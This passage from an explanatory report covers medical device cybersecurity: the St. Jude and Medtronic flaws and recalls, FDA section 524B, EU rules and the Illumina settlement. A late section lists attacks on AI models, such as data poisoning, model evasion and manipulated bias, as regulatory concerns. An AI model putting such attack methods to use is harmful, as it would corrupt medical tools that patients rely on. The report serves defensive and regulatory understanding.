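The case against Muddy Waters is that it disclosed the flaws before patients had any protection. Patients waited more than four months for the transmitter patch, a year for the pacemaker firmware and about 20 months for the defibrillator firmware. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) argues that immediate publication often produces a prompt fix, but also starts a race between defenders and attackers that may put patients at greater risk. No attacker is known to have exploited the flaws during the delay, but Muddy Waters could not have known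 that none would when it published.

The short sale made this conflict worse. A short seller profits when investors are surprised, so it has a financial reason not to give the manufacturer time to prepare a repair. It also profits from a fall in the share price whether or not its claims are accurate. Muddy Waters deserves some credit for disclosing its position, which let readers discount the report, but the disclosure did not help patients who already had a St. Jude device.

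Woods and colleagues favour coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and works with the manufacturer on a response. They describe a researcher who did this successfully with an insulin pump maker, but acknowledge that many manufacturers have threatened researchers with legal action, which makes private reporting less attractive. By 2019, nearly 20 companies had published procedures for receiving such reports.

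Muddy Waters' disclosure probably sped up the repairs. A private report to St. Jude and the FDA, with a firm date for publication, might have achieved much the same with less danger to patients, though St. Jude's later denials make it hard to be confident. The companies quietly settled the lawsuit in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so it did not resolve the dispute.

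### Years without a known attack

In August 2017, the FDA knew of no attack that had harmed any of the 465,000 patients. Treating the patients as 465,000 independent trials without a failure, the binomial formula would give a 95% upper bound of 0.00064% on the rate of harm, or about three patients. This bound is roughly a fifth of the forecast rate of complete failure during the update. A doctor who accepted the calculation would conclude that the update was more dangerous than the attacks and advise every patient to refuse it.

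The arithmetic is correct, but the data don't measure the risk of attack. Many of the devices had been in patients for years before the flaws became public in August 2016. Data from those years can help estimate how batteries and wires wear out, but not what people would do after reading the report. The patients also weren't independent trials, since an attacker who succeeded with one pacemaker could try the same method on another.

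Saxon and colleagues nevertheless considered deferring the update justifiable, partly because nobody had reported a security breach in these devices. Saxon had chaired St. Jude's advisory board on cybersecurity. The conclusion may be right for many patients, but the difficulty of an attack is a better reason for it. An attacker had to be highly skilled and close to the patient, and no ready-made software for the attack was public in August 2017. Doctors can check from time to time whether these obstacles remain. If someone published such software, much of the reason for deferring the update would be gone, even if there had still been no reported attacks.

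Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counted 18 FDA warnings about the security of medical devices and related systems between June 2013 and January 2025, none of which involved a reported injury or death. This is some evidence that attackers have had little interest in harming patients this way, or have found it too difficult. But Woods and colleagues point out that most devices keep no log of their activity, so, as with the Contec monitor, attacks could have gone unnoticed. In the case of the woman on the couch, doctors had access to the defibrillator within hours and still could not establish what her heart had been doing when the device shocked her.

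## Medtronic insulin pumps and pacemaker programmers

In 2018 and 2019, Medtronic had two security problems that were harder to fix than the one in Abbott's pacemakers, which Abbott repaired with a three-minute firmware update. Medtronic could not adequately patch its older insulin pumps, so patients had to replace them or accept the risk. The programmers that doctors use to adjust its pacemakers and defibrillators downloaded their own updates over an inadequately protected internet connection. Medtronic turned that connection off, which also removed the fastest way to deliver repairs.

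### The remote controllers

An insulin pump is a small wearable computer that delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. It gives a steady background supply and larger doses, called boluses, usually at meals. Medtronic's older models, the MiniMed 508 and the MiniMed Paradigm series, communicated by radio with glucose meters, sensors and an optional remote controller. The controller let patients take a bolus while the pump stayed hidden under their clothes.

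Security researchers had warned about these pumps for years. CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* credits early work by Nathanael Paul, Jay Radcliffe and Barnaby Jack, and later work by Billy Rios, Jonathan Butts and Jesse Young. In May 2018, Medtronic learned that someone near a patient could copy the controller's radio signal and replay it later to deliver an unwanted bolus of insulin.

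Medtronic's *URGENT FIELD SAFETY NOTIFICATION* (2018), sent on 7 August, told customers that they did not need to replace anything and could keep using the controller if they took precautions, such as turning off the bolus option between uses. It also listed six conditions for an attack. The patient must have enabled remote control, registered a controller and turned on the bolus option. An attacker with the right equipment must be nearby when the patient uses the controller, and nearby again to replay the signal. The patient must also ignore the pump's alert.

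Of the six conditions for an attack, the first three are true of anyone who uses the controller normally, and an attacker would arrange the next two. That leaves the alert, which protects a patient who notices it and stops the dose, but a sleeping patient might not notice. Treating the six conditions as independent, each with a one in ten chance, would give a probability of one in a million and make an attack seem too unlikely.

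Three years later, Medtronic changed its advice in an October letter, *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE RECALL* (2021), telling patients to stop using the controllers immediately and return them because it had decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. The letter listed the same six conditions and still reported no injuries, so the change seems to reflect the company's judgement more than new evidence.

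Medtronic also disclosed in the 2021 letter that its first notice, in 2018, had gone only to patients with pumps under warranty. The company had distributed the controllers since 1999, so some people with the oldest equipment may have waited three years for a warning. Medtronic had described the 2018 notice as the lowest level of recall. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, the most serious, according to Healio's *Medtronic expands recall of insulin pump controllers due to cybersecurity risks* (2021).

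HC3's *Medtronic Insulin Pump Remote Controller Amplify Alert* (2021), a US government warning to the health sector, reports more than 31,000 vulnerable units. The FDA's recall records, which include foreign sales, give much higher totals. RegDataLab's *Z-0178-2020 Class I Terminated* (2019) lists 141,519 controllers of one model, and RegDataLab's *Z-0177-2020 Class I Terminated* (2019) lists 90,213 of the other.

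### The pump recall of 2019

An attacker who replayed a controller's signal could make the pump deliver an extra bolus of insulin. A second flaw, announced on 27 June 2019, could let an attacker change the pump's settings. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), an unauthorised person nearby could connect wirelessly and make the pump deliver too much insulin, causing low blood sugar. They could also stop delivery, leading to high blood sugar and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

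The FDA knew of no patients harmed in this way, and Medtronic had no confirmed reports of pump tampering. CISA judged that an attack would take a high level of skill. As with the Contec monitor, the lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because a patient whose pump had been tampered with would probably blame the low blood sugar on a miscalculated dose.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA warns about potential cybersecurity concerns with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2019) reports that Medtronic had identified 4,000 American patients who might be using the pumps and was working with distributors to find more. That figure counts the patients Medtronic could find rather than the pumps it had sold. RegDataLab's *Z-1583-2020 Class II Ongoing* (2020) lists 34,777 units of a single model, the Paradigm 512. Many of those were presumably no longer in use by 2019, but Medtronic would have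 had trouble finding anyone who had bought one second-hand.

No software patch could adequately fix the pumps. The weakness was in their radio protocol, which did not properly check who sent a command or whether the sender had permission. The meters, sensors and other accessories also used radio, so a pump with stricter checks would probably have rejected equipment that patients already owned. Medtronic's newer 600 series avoided the flaw by using a different, encrypted form of communication.

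The FDA told patients to switch to a better-protected pump. Medtronic set up an exchange programme and suggested that patients discuss switching with their doctors. Its letter to patients, *URGENT FIELD SAFETY NOTIFICATION*, offered eligible people an upgrade or a "lower cost product exchange", so a new pump was not necessarily free. In countries without a newer model, Medtronic advised patients to keep their pumps and take precautions, such as watching for alerts and cancelling any bolus they had not requested.

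In January 2023, Medtronic wrote again to people still using the pumps. Medtronic's *URGENT* (2023) reported no confirmed attacks and said that patients did not have to replace their pumps because of the flaw, which was weaker advice than the FDA's in 2019. Medtronic was already about to discontinue the pumps that April.

The replacement pumps also had security problems. In September 2022, Medtronic began recalling 399,651 newer pumps over another vulnerability, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-0193-2023* (2022). The recall included the MiniMed 670G, the model Medtronic had recommended to patients in 2019. Replacing a pump removes its known flaws, but the new pump may have undiscovered ones.

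### An accurate dose of the wrong amount

An intruder who changes an insulin pump's settings can harm the patient without making the pump malfunction. Suppose a manufacturer has shown, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of a pump's doses differ from the commanded amount. If an intruder commands ten units and the pump delivers ten, that dose counts as a success, even if the patient needed none.

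The radiologists in the CT-scan experiment had the same problem when they accurately described tumours that did not exist. A false insulin command may do harm sooner, because no doctor reviews it before the pump acts. If someone doubles the background supply of insulin, the pump will also keep delivering the doubled amount with its usual accuracy until the patient notices.

The manufacturer therefore has to show separately that the pump acts only on commands from the patient or the patient's own equipment, a requirement the older MiniMed pumps could not meet.

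### Why some patients kept the old pumps

Some patients valued the openness that worried the FDA. Because the old pumps accepted commands from other devices, people with diabetes could connect one to a glucose sensor and a small computer running software that patients had written. The software checked the patient's glucose level every few minutes, predicted where it was heading, and raised or lowered the pump's insulin delivery. Patients with an ordinary pump have to make these adjustments themselves, which they can't do while asleep.

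When patients began building these systems, no manufacturer sold anything comparable. According to *FDA Warns of Cyber Risk With Medtronic Insulin Pumps* (Mulero, 2019), the first automated insulin delivery device was the 670G, in 2016. The pump was useful to anyone who had built a system before then because it lacked access control, since a pump that rejected commands from strangers would have rejected their software too.

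The official precautions conflicted with this use, because the FDA and Medtronic told patients to connect their pumps only to Medtronic devices and software. Patients who followed this advice but kept the old pump would lose the automation, and the pump would still have the flaw.

Keeping the pump was reasonable if its benefit outweighed the risk of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that automation prevents one dangerous episode of low blood sugar a year for every 50 users. Among 1,000 users, attackers would have to cause more than 20 such episodes a year to outweigh that benefit. Nobody had confirmed even one attack. Even if the true rate of prevention were different, such a rare danger would be unlikely to outweigh any substantial medical benefit.

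The comparison also has to include harm from the home-built system itself, since a programming error or a faulty sensor reading could cause an overdose without any attacker. Gordon (2019), in *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked*, mentions that such do-it-yourself systems are outside FDA regulation. Their builders therefore did not have to demonstrate a failure rate to the agency. The manufacturer's tests would not provide that rate either, since they did not cover a pump controlled by a patient's program. Some users may have known their systems well enough to judge them safe, but that is a different kind of evidence from a statistical guarantee.

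By 2019, Medtronic was offering an automated pump in exchange for older ones, which weakened the case for keeping an old pump. But some patients could not get the new model in their country, and others might have had to pay for it. Patients whose blood sugar was already well controlled also had a fair reason to hesitate before switching.

### Programmers that could accept someone else's software

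Unlike patients who chose the risk by building their own systems, patients with a Medtronic pacemaker had no say in how their clinic's programmer got its software.

A programmer is a computer that doctors use when they implant a pacemaker or defibrillator and at later check-ups. It reads the implant's data, checks its battery and changes its settings. Medtronic staff sometimes also use it to update the implant's software. Two models, the CareLink 2090 and the CareLink Encore 29901, could get new software over the internet from Medtronic's distribution network, or from a USB device that a Medtronic representative plugged in.

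Updates sent over the internet were supposed to travel through a protected connection, but the programmers did not check that they were still using it before downloading, according to an FDA notice summarised in DAIC's *FDA Says Medtronic is Updating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Implantable Cardiac Device* (2018). An attacker might therefore be able to install software that did not come from Medtronic. The FDA confirmed that an unauthorised person could change how the programmer worked, or change the implanted device during surgery or a check-up.

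The flaw affected about 34,000 programmers worldwide, according to *Medtronic disables pacemaker programmer updates over hack concern* (Finkle, 2018). The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic CareLink Encore 29901 Programmer* (2018) covers 4,072 of them and attributes the problem to software design. RegDataLab's *Z-0406-2019 Class II Ongoing* (2018) lists the other 30,172. Medtronic had no reports of attacks or patient harm.

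Updates are meant to replace tested software with newer tested software, but if a device does not properly check them, an intruder can use the update route to install untested software. A pacemaker identical to the one the FDA approved may still pace badly if an altered programmer has given it the wrong settings.

One programmer also serves many patients. If a clinic uses it to check 600 different patients a year, a single false update could affect all 600 within a year. An attacker using the insulin pump flaw would have to get close to each patient.

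### The researchers' complaint

Rios's security firm, WhiteScope, sent Medtronic a 22-page report on the CareLink 2090 in January 2017. Medtronic did not publish its first security bulletin about it until 27 February 2018. *Medical device company criticized for lax response to hacking vulnerability* (Winant, 2018) reproduces a news report in which Rios complained that this work should have taken weeks. He called it probably the most frustrating disclosure he had experienced with any medical device and said he would probably take future findings straight to regulators.

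Medtronic conceded that its response had taken "longer than all of us expected" and promised to be quicker, but said its staff had determined early on that the flaw did not affect patient safety.

Medtronic had used this early safety judgement to explain its slow response, but further review showed that it was wrong. In June 2018 the company issued an update that described a more serious risk. It then reviewed the findings again with the FDA, Rios and Butts. Medtronic acknowledged in its *Security bulletins* (2018) that this review showed an attacker might exploit some of the flaws remotely, and that patients could be harmed if the company did not address them.

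Some outsiders were more sympathetic. Todd Carpenter, chief engineer at the security firm Adventium Labs, warned in the same news report that a manufacturer can hurt people by rushing out a fix. Kevin Wheelan, chief of staff at a Dallas heart hospital, told the Star Tribune that the combination of events an attack would require was almost impossible to imagine outside a staged demonstration. Wheelan had worked on Medtronic's clinical studies, but his practical point is fair, because an attacker would probably have to break into a hospital's network and also get close to the patient.

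Carpenter's warning is a good argument against rushing new software into a pacemaker, as the failed installations of Abbott's update showed, but a much weaker one against switching off internet updates. Switching them off required no new software in the programmer or the implant, and representatives could already deliver updates by USB. Medtronic could probably have relied on USB updates from 2017 while it studied the problem. Instead, as Finkle reports, it kept the internet updates running until shortly before the October announcement, with tighter security controls and more monitoring.

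### Updates by hand

On 5 October 2018, the FDA approved Medtronic's plan to block the programmers from the distribution network, and the block took effect on 11 October, 21 months after WhiteScope's report. From then on, a doctor who tried to install an update over the internet got an error message, and a Medtronic representative had to bring new software on a secured USB device.

Doctors could otherwise use the programmers as before, because adjusting an implant does not require an internet connection. The FDA advised them to do so, but to keep the programmers under the clinic's control and on well-managed networks. It recommended against replacing implants as a precaution and said they did not need reprogramming.

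Delivering updates by hand makes a mass attack harder, since an intruder would have to corrupt many USB devices or the source they were copied from, but it also slows repairs. If a representative could update five programmers a day, updating all 34,244 once would take about 6,850 working days of staff time. Clinics waiting for the update would still have the fault it was supposed to fix.

In March 2019, while the internet route was still closed, Medtronic disclosed further vulnerabilities, in the radio link between its programmers and some of its defibrillators. The repair would require new software on the programmers. Medtronic reopened the internet route in January 2020, more than 15 months after the shutdown, once it had dealt with the original problem. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020), sent to customers that March, said that programmers would get the radio repair when the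 software was available. The shutdown therefore may not have delayed this repair, but if the software had been ready in 2019, representatives would have had to carry it from clinic to clinic.

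## What regulators now require of device makers

When Medtronic closed its update network in 2018, no US statute specifically covered medical device cybersecurity. The FDA had published advice for manufacturers on new devices in 2014 and on devices already in use in 2016. It could also act against unsafe products under its general powers. In December 2022, Congress turned part of that advice into law by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new connected device must now show the FDA how it will keep the device secure.

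The FDA asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit each weakness in a device. It holds that nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from past events, and the law sets no maximum for that probability. A device can therefore reach the market with a measured failure rate for ordinary use but no comparable figure for tampering.

### Section 524B

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to "cyber devices", which it defines as devices that contain software validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

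In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device, the FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. It includes any device that could connect by any route, whether or not the manufacturer meant it to. A USB port that only service technicians use is enough, and so is the magnetic link between an implant and its programmer. This makes engineering sense because hospitals connect equipment in ways its makers never planned. A court might read the words more narrowly, because a USB port is not itself an internet connection.

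The manufacturer of a cyber device has three main duties:

1. Give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure.
2. Maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and make updates available.
3. Give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones.

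The law therefore requires manufacturers of new cyber devices to practice coordinated disclosure, which Woods and colleagues were still recommending in 2019. Manufacturers must also fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that they can justify, and critical flaws that could cause "uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible.

Section 524B requires manufacturers to make updates available but does not require anyone to install them. Abbott's pacemaker firmware would have met this requirement, although Abbott estimated that only about a quarter of active devices had received its security updates by 2019.

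When someone discovers a flaw in a component that many manufacturers use, a hospital can check the bill of materials to see which of its devices contain that component. The list is much less useful against a hidden function like the one in Contec's monitor, because it names the components without describing everything they do.

*It's the Law Now* (Won and Shapiro, 2023) explains that the section took effect on 29 March 2023 and was added on 1 October to the FDA's "refuse to accept" checklist, which the agency uses to turn away incomplete applications before review. Failing to maintain the required processes or provide updates is also a prohibited act under the wider statute, so the duties continue after the device goes on sale.

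### What the guidance asks manufacturers to show

Section 524B is less than a page long, and the FDA explains how to comply with it in much longer guidance. The agency replaced its 2014 guidance in 2023, issued another version with a section on cyber devices in June 2025, and replaced that version on 3 February 2026.

The latest revision of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance changed little about security. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the revision replaced references to the FDA's old quality rules with ones to its new rules, which incorporate the international standard ISO 13485. *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision as a Level 2 guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications.

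The FDA wants manufacturers to begin with a threat model, a systematic account of who might attack a device and how. It recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages on it. A manufacturer that does so cannot also assume that live inputs are genuine. It would have to design a CT scanner, for example, so that the receiving computer could detect an altered scan.

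The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe the whole route by which updates reach a device. Its example is the path from a manufacturer's server to the device a clinic uses to program heart implants, the route Medtronic had to close. The manufacturer should protect the entire path, including the parts that run through other companies' technology.

The application should also explain how an attack could harm many patients at once. The FDA gives the example of all the bedside monitors on a network restarting together, which would leave staff unable to watch every patient. An average failure rate per monitor would not show this danger.

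Manufacturers should then test their defences, including by hiring or assigning people to try to break in. The FDA wants to know how independent these testers were, how long they worked and what methods they used. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit that firm's original report. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to leave an outside party's findings out of its risk estimates, as St. Jude did.

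The FDA also recommends that devices record security events, such as login attempts, and that manufacturers tell users how to read the records. If manufacturers follow this advice, a period without known attacks will eventually be stronger evidence that no attack occurred than it is for devices that keep no log.

### Why the FDA does not ask for a probability of attack

In its guidance, the FDA observes that security failures are hard to predict because they can be intentional or accidental. The agency concludes that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident occurring" from historical data or modelling. Manufacturers should instead judge exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness in the device or the system around it.

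The FDA moves rather quickly from "difficult" to "not possible". For common crimes, past data give a usable estimate. For example, the FBI's count of ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025 would improve a guess at the number for 2026.

The claim is much stronger for a particular flaw in a particular device, such as one in St. Jude's pacemakers, because modeling the attacks requires an attack rate as an input, and nobody has one.

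For ordinary safety risks, by contrast, manufacturers use the international standard ISO 14971, under which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a pump's battery fails once per 10,000 years of combined use across all pumps, and one failure in 20 injures a patient. The manufacturer then expects one injury per 200,000 years of use. It can compare this figure with a limit it set in advance, and another year of records will make the estimate more precise.

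If the same pump has a flaw that would let someone on the hospital's network stop it, ten thousand pump-years without an attack are not evidence that the flaw is safe. To assess exploitability, an engineer would ask whether an attacker needs a password, has to be in the room, or must wait for a nurse to press a button, and whether attack software is already circulating. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA suggested rating these factors with a published scoring system and plotting the result against the severity of the possible harm. If the combination is unacceptable, the risk is "uncontrolled", a term Congress later used in section 524B.

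An exploitability score only ranks weaknesses. A flaw that scores 8 out of 10 is easier or more damaging to exploit than one that scores 4, but it is not twice as likely to hurt someone.

The two kinds of assessment also age differently. The FDA expects a weakness to become easier to exploit over a device's life, so if a hired tester can exploit it today, criminals are more likely to be able to later. It recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, such as every year. It also wants manufacturers to remove any flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, because attackers have already shown that they will try to use those flaws.

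The FDA gives the example of a software bug that users occasionally trigger by accident. The manufacturer may reasonably accept the bug as a rare fault, but must assess it again as a security weakness because an attacker could trigger it continuously.

### How the two assessments fit together

The FDA recommends a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment, with a documented method for passing risks from one to the other. It refers manufacturers to the industry documents AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 for details. In outline, the manufacturer uses the threat model to list possible attacks, scores each one before and after adding protections, and transfers any that could hurt a patient to the safety assessment.

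Security findings are hard to carry over into the safety assessment, which normally needs a probability that the security assessment doesn't provide. A manufacturer can get around this by splitting the probability of harm into the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that a successful attack injures the patient. Doctors may be able to estimate the second. For example, if a pump delivers ten times the intended dose of a drug, clinical experience gives a fair idea of how many patients would be harmed.

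For the remaining factor, the chance of a successful attack, the FDA gives manufacturers of devices not yet on sale two options. They can assume the worst, which amounts to setting that chance at 1, and add suitable protections, or they can justify a more favourable assessment that will hold for the device's whole life. The limit on total harm in the opening section also assumed the worst, by counting every compromise as certain harm.

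ISO 14971 already has a similar provision. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, it must list the possible consequences and use those to decide what to do. Safety and security therefore differ less sharply than the FDA's wording suggests, since the method that safety engineers use as a fallback is the normal one in security.

Manufacturers also have to check that a protection against one kind of risk does not create another. Contec's patch, for example, removed a route for intruders but also removed central monitoring. The FDA adds that manufacturers should not design security controls to prevent users from accessing their own data. Some of the patients who kept old MiniMed pumps would welcome this, but they also needed to send commands to the pump, and the FDA's statement covers only data.

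Exploitability works well for decisions about a new design. Changing a design before sale is relatively cheap and no patient depends on the device yet, so a manufacturer can afford to remove a weakness that might never be exploited. Exploitability is much less helpful to a doctor deciding whether to update a pacemaker already in someone's chest, as the St. Jude recall showed. It also doesn't give manufacturers what they need to calculate an overall safety figure, because showing that an attack is difficult doesn't provide a probability of compromise to add to the guaranteed failure rate.

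### The draft guidance on AI devices

The general security guidance covers devices that contain AI, but it does not explain how someone might attack a model. The FDA took that up in a separate draft in January 2025, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a law firm's commentary, lists seven risks that the FDA links to cyber threats:

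| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds false or altered data to what the model learns from |
| Model inversion or stealing | Someone uses the model's answers to reconstruct private data or copy the model |
| Model evasion | Someone alters an input so that the model misreads it |
| Data leakage | Someone obtains confidential training data or patient data |
| Exploited overfitting | Someone takes advantage of a model that relies too closely on its training cases |
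| Manipulated bias | Someone makes the model less accurate for certain patients |
| Performance drift | The model becomes less accurate because the data it receives have changed |

Poisoning and evasion (a form of input tampering) are the threats that most directly undermine a statistical guarantee. Stealing a model or its training data mainly threatens privacy and business, though a thief can practise attacks on a stolen copy of the model. Drift usually has innocent causes, such as a new scanner, but an attacker could also cause it by changing the data a model receives. Listing drift as a security risk is useful because a manufacturer will then consider both explanations when accuracy falls.

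The draft also covers the integrity of test data, but mainly the integrity of the manufacturer's own procedures. According to McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances*, the FDA asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, how the manufacturer cleaned, labelled, stored and controlled its data, and how well the data represent the patients who will use the device.

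FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, a post on developing AI devices, advises manufacturers to sequester the test data, use none of it in development, leave it uncleaned, and have a process to prevent unauthorised access.

Restricting access to the test data protects against an employee or intruder who wants to swap difficult cases for easy ones. The advice against cleaning the data has a similar purpose, because a manufacturer that discards blurred scans will overestimate how the device performs in a hospital that has some. But this advice could conflict with the need to remove false records. If a manufacturer learns that a clinic invented patients, it should not keep those cases merely to avoid cleaning the data. It could exclude the clinic's records without looking at how the model performed on them, and report the exclusion and the reason.

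None of this would expose a clinic that falsified its records before sending them. Judging by the letters to the Chinese laboratories, the missing step is a comparison of the submitted data with original records and with data from other studies.

The draft has no legal force, and its cover is marked as not for implementation. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal year 2026, to be published only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If the agency finishes at the end of that fiscal year, almost 33 months will have passed since the draft.

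On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards. It also plans to draft guidance on such devices during fiscal 2027. Until these documents are final, manufacturers of AI devices must work from section 524B and the general security guidance, and can use the 2025 draft as an indication of what FDA reviewers may ask.

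### The European Union

European law is more explicit about attacks on AI models. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act counts an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is required for most devices that use software to diagnose or treat patients.

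Binding European law covers poisoning and evasion, whereas the FDA addresses them in a draft recommendation. The practical difference is smaller, because the European law's term "appropriate" leaves much of the substance to technical standards and assessors. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum chance of attack. Like section 524B, it requires manufacturers to take security measures without specifying how much risk may remain.

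EU device law also sets security requirements that apply whether or not a device uses AI. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, and a parallel regulation on laboratory and other diagnostic tests since 26 May 2022. Both require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Manufacturers must also specify the minimum hardware, network and security requirements for running the software, such as protection against unauthorised access.

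As of December 2026, the AI Act's requirements for AI in medical devices, including Article 15, do not yet apply. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set their starting date as 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A system already on the market when the requirements start will be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

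### The Illumina settlement

Manufacturers can also have to pay for poor security without the FDA bringing a case. In July 2025 Illumina, a California company that makes DNA sequencers, agreed to pay the US government $9.8 million over security flaws in its machines. The case came under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money.

According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, Illumina sold federal agencies ten sequencer models with vulnerable software between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that the company knowingly failed to build security into the software and to monitor it after sale, gave its security staff too few resources, and did not adequately correct design features that had introduced flaws. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to follow security standards from the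 International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The flaws could affect the accuracy of results as well as the privacy of genetic data. In April 2023 the FDA warned that someone who exploited a flaw in this software could make sequencers used for clinical diagnosis give altered results or none at all. The company recalled its MiSeq line that year over security concerns, according to News From The States' *Whistleblower who said biotech manufacturer defrauded federal agencies settles lawsuit*.

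The government contended that Illumina's claims for payment were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred", because the agencies had paid for equipment with undisclosed weaknesses. It did not say that anyone had attacked a sequencer. Its argument fits the FDA's emphasis on exploitability. A company's promise that a product is secure can be false on the day of sale, and the buyer can prove this without a breach.

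No court tested this theory. Illumina denied the allegations, and the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* states that the company's liability has not been determined. In The Record's *Biotech contractor settles for $9.8 million with DOJ over alleged cybersecurity lapses*, a spokesperson said Illumina had fixed the software between 2022 and 2024 and settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider*, written by lawyers who advise government contractors, argues that the lack of a breach should still affect whether the government can prove damages and how large they are.

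The $9.8 million included $4.3 million in restitution. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had brought the lawsuit in 2023 on the government's behalf, received $1.9 million. A reward of that size gives employees a strong reason to come forward, and they are often the only people who know that a company isn't carrying out most of its security programme.

The False Claims Act protects only government money, however, so a private hospital that bought the same sequencer with its own funds could not use the Act to recover the price. The settlement also did not enforce section 524B, which took effect only in the last six months of the period in question.

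### Advice that manufacturers can decline

Most of the detail in the FDA's rules is optional. The agency states that its guidance is not binding and that "should" means a recommendation. For example, a manufacturer could leave out the analysis of harm to many patients without breaking the law, as long as it met section 524B in another way.

The FDA's expectations are not binding, but the agency has considerable leverage because manufacturers need its permission to sell a device. The FDA describes a hypothetical alarm system for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to resist a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate evidence that the alarms were safe, the agency would probably refuse to clear the system. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) therefore advises companies to check that their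 practices meet the FDA's expectations.

There is also a good argument for keeping the detail out of law. Congress allowed the FDA to add binding requirements by regulation, but regulations take years to change, and a list of approved defences written in 2016 would look dated now. The disadvantage is that section 524B does not define "reasonable assurance", so manufacturers and reviewers can disagree about what it requires.

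### Devices from before the law

The more serious limitation is that section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits an application and does not require manufacturers to reapply for devices the FDA has already cleared. Contec's monitor could connect to a network and would almost certainly count as a cyber device today, but the FDA cleared it in 2011. St. Jude's pacemakers and Medtronic's older pumps also reached the market long before the law.

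Replacing old equipment takes a long time. If a hospital replaced a tenth of its original devices each year after the law took effect in March 2023, always with models that had gone through the new review, more than 60% of its devices would still be old ones at the end of 2026. The share that hasn't gone through that review could be higher, since a manufacturer can keep selling a model cleared before the law took effect until it makes a change that needs a new application.

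A note to the statute preserves the FDA's existing authority over the safety of devices, including the security of those it cleared before 29 December 2022. The FDA used its general powers when it inspected Contec and moved to stop its imports. Those powers let it act against a device once someone has found a problem, but they don't require the manufacturer of an old monitor to produce a threat model or a list of components.

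For devices in use, the FDA recommends that manufacturers assess each new flaw separately for every version, since some hospitals will have installed an update and others won't. It also wants them to announce in advance when support will end and to explain that the risk will probably grow afterwards. The manufacturer can then transfer responsibility for managing the risk to the user, if the user is able to accept it. A large hospital may be able to isolate an unsupported device on its own network, but a patient with an old insulin pump has far fewer options.

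### Documents and actual security

Before a device is sold, the FDA reviews almost nothing except documents that the manufacturer wrote or paid for. These documents cannot prove that a device is completely secure, since the FDA says no device can be. At most, they can show that competent people looked for weaknesses and fixed the important ones they found.

A penetration test is weaker evidence of safety than a failure-free statistical trial of similar length. Testers who make 3,000 unsuccessful attempts to break into a device cannot conclude that at most 0.1% of future attempts will succeed, because their attempts are not a random sample of the ones attackers will make. An attacker who thinks of a new method may succeed every time. The testers' report is still useful, especially if they were skilled and independent, but it supports a judgement about how hard the device is to break into rather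 than an estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

The percentage of identified vulnerabilities that a manufacturer has patched, one of the measures the FDA recommends collecting, can also mislead. If a company finds 10 flaws and patches 9, it scores 90%. If it searches harder, finds 40 and patches 30, it scores 75%, although it has removed more than three times as many flaws. A reviewer who compared companies by this percentage alone would reward the one that searched less. The FDA also asks how long patches take to develop and to reach devices in use, and a company would find it harder to improve those times by searching less.

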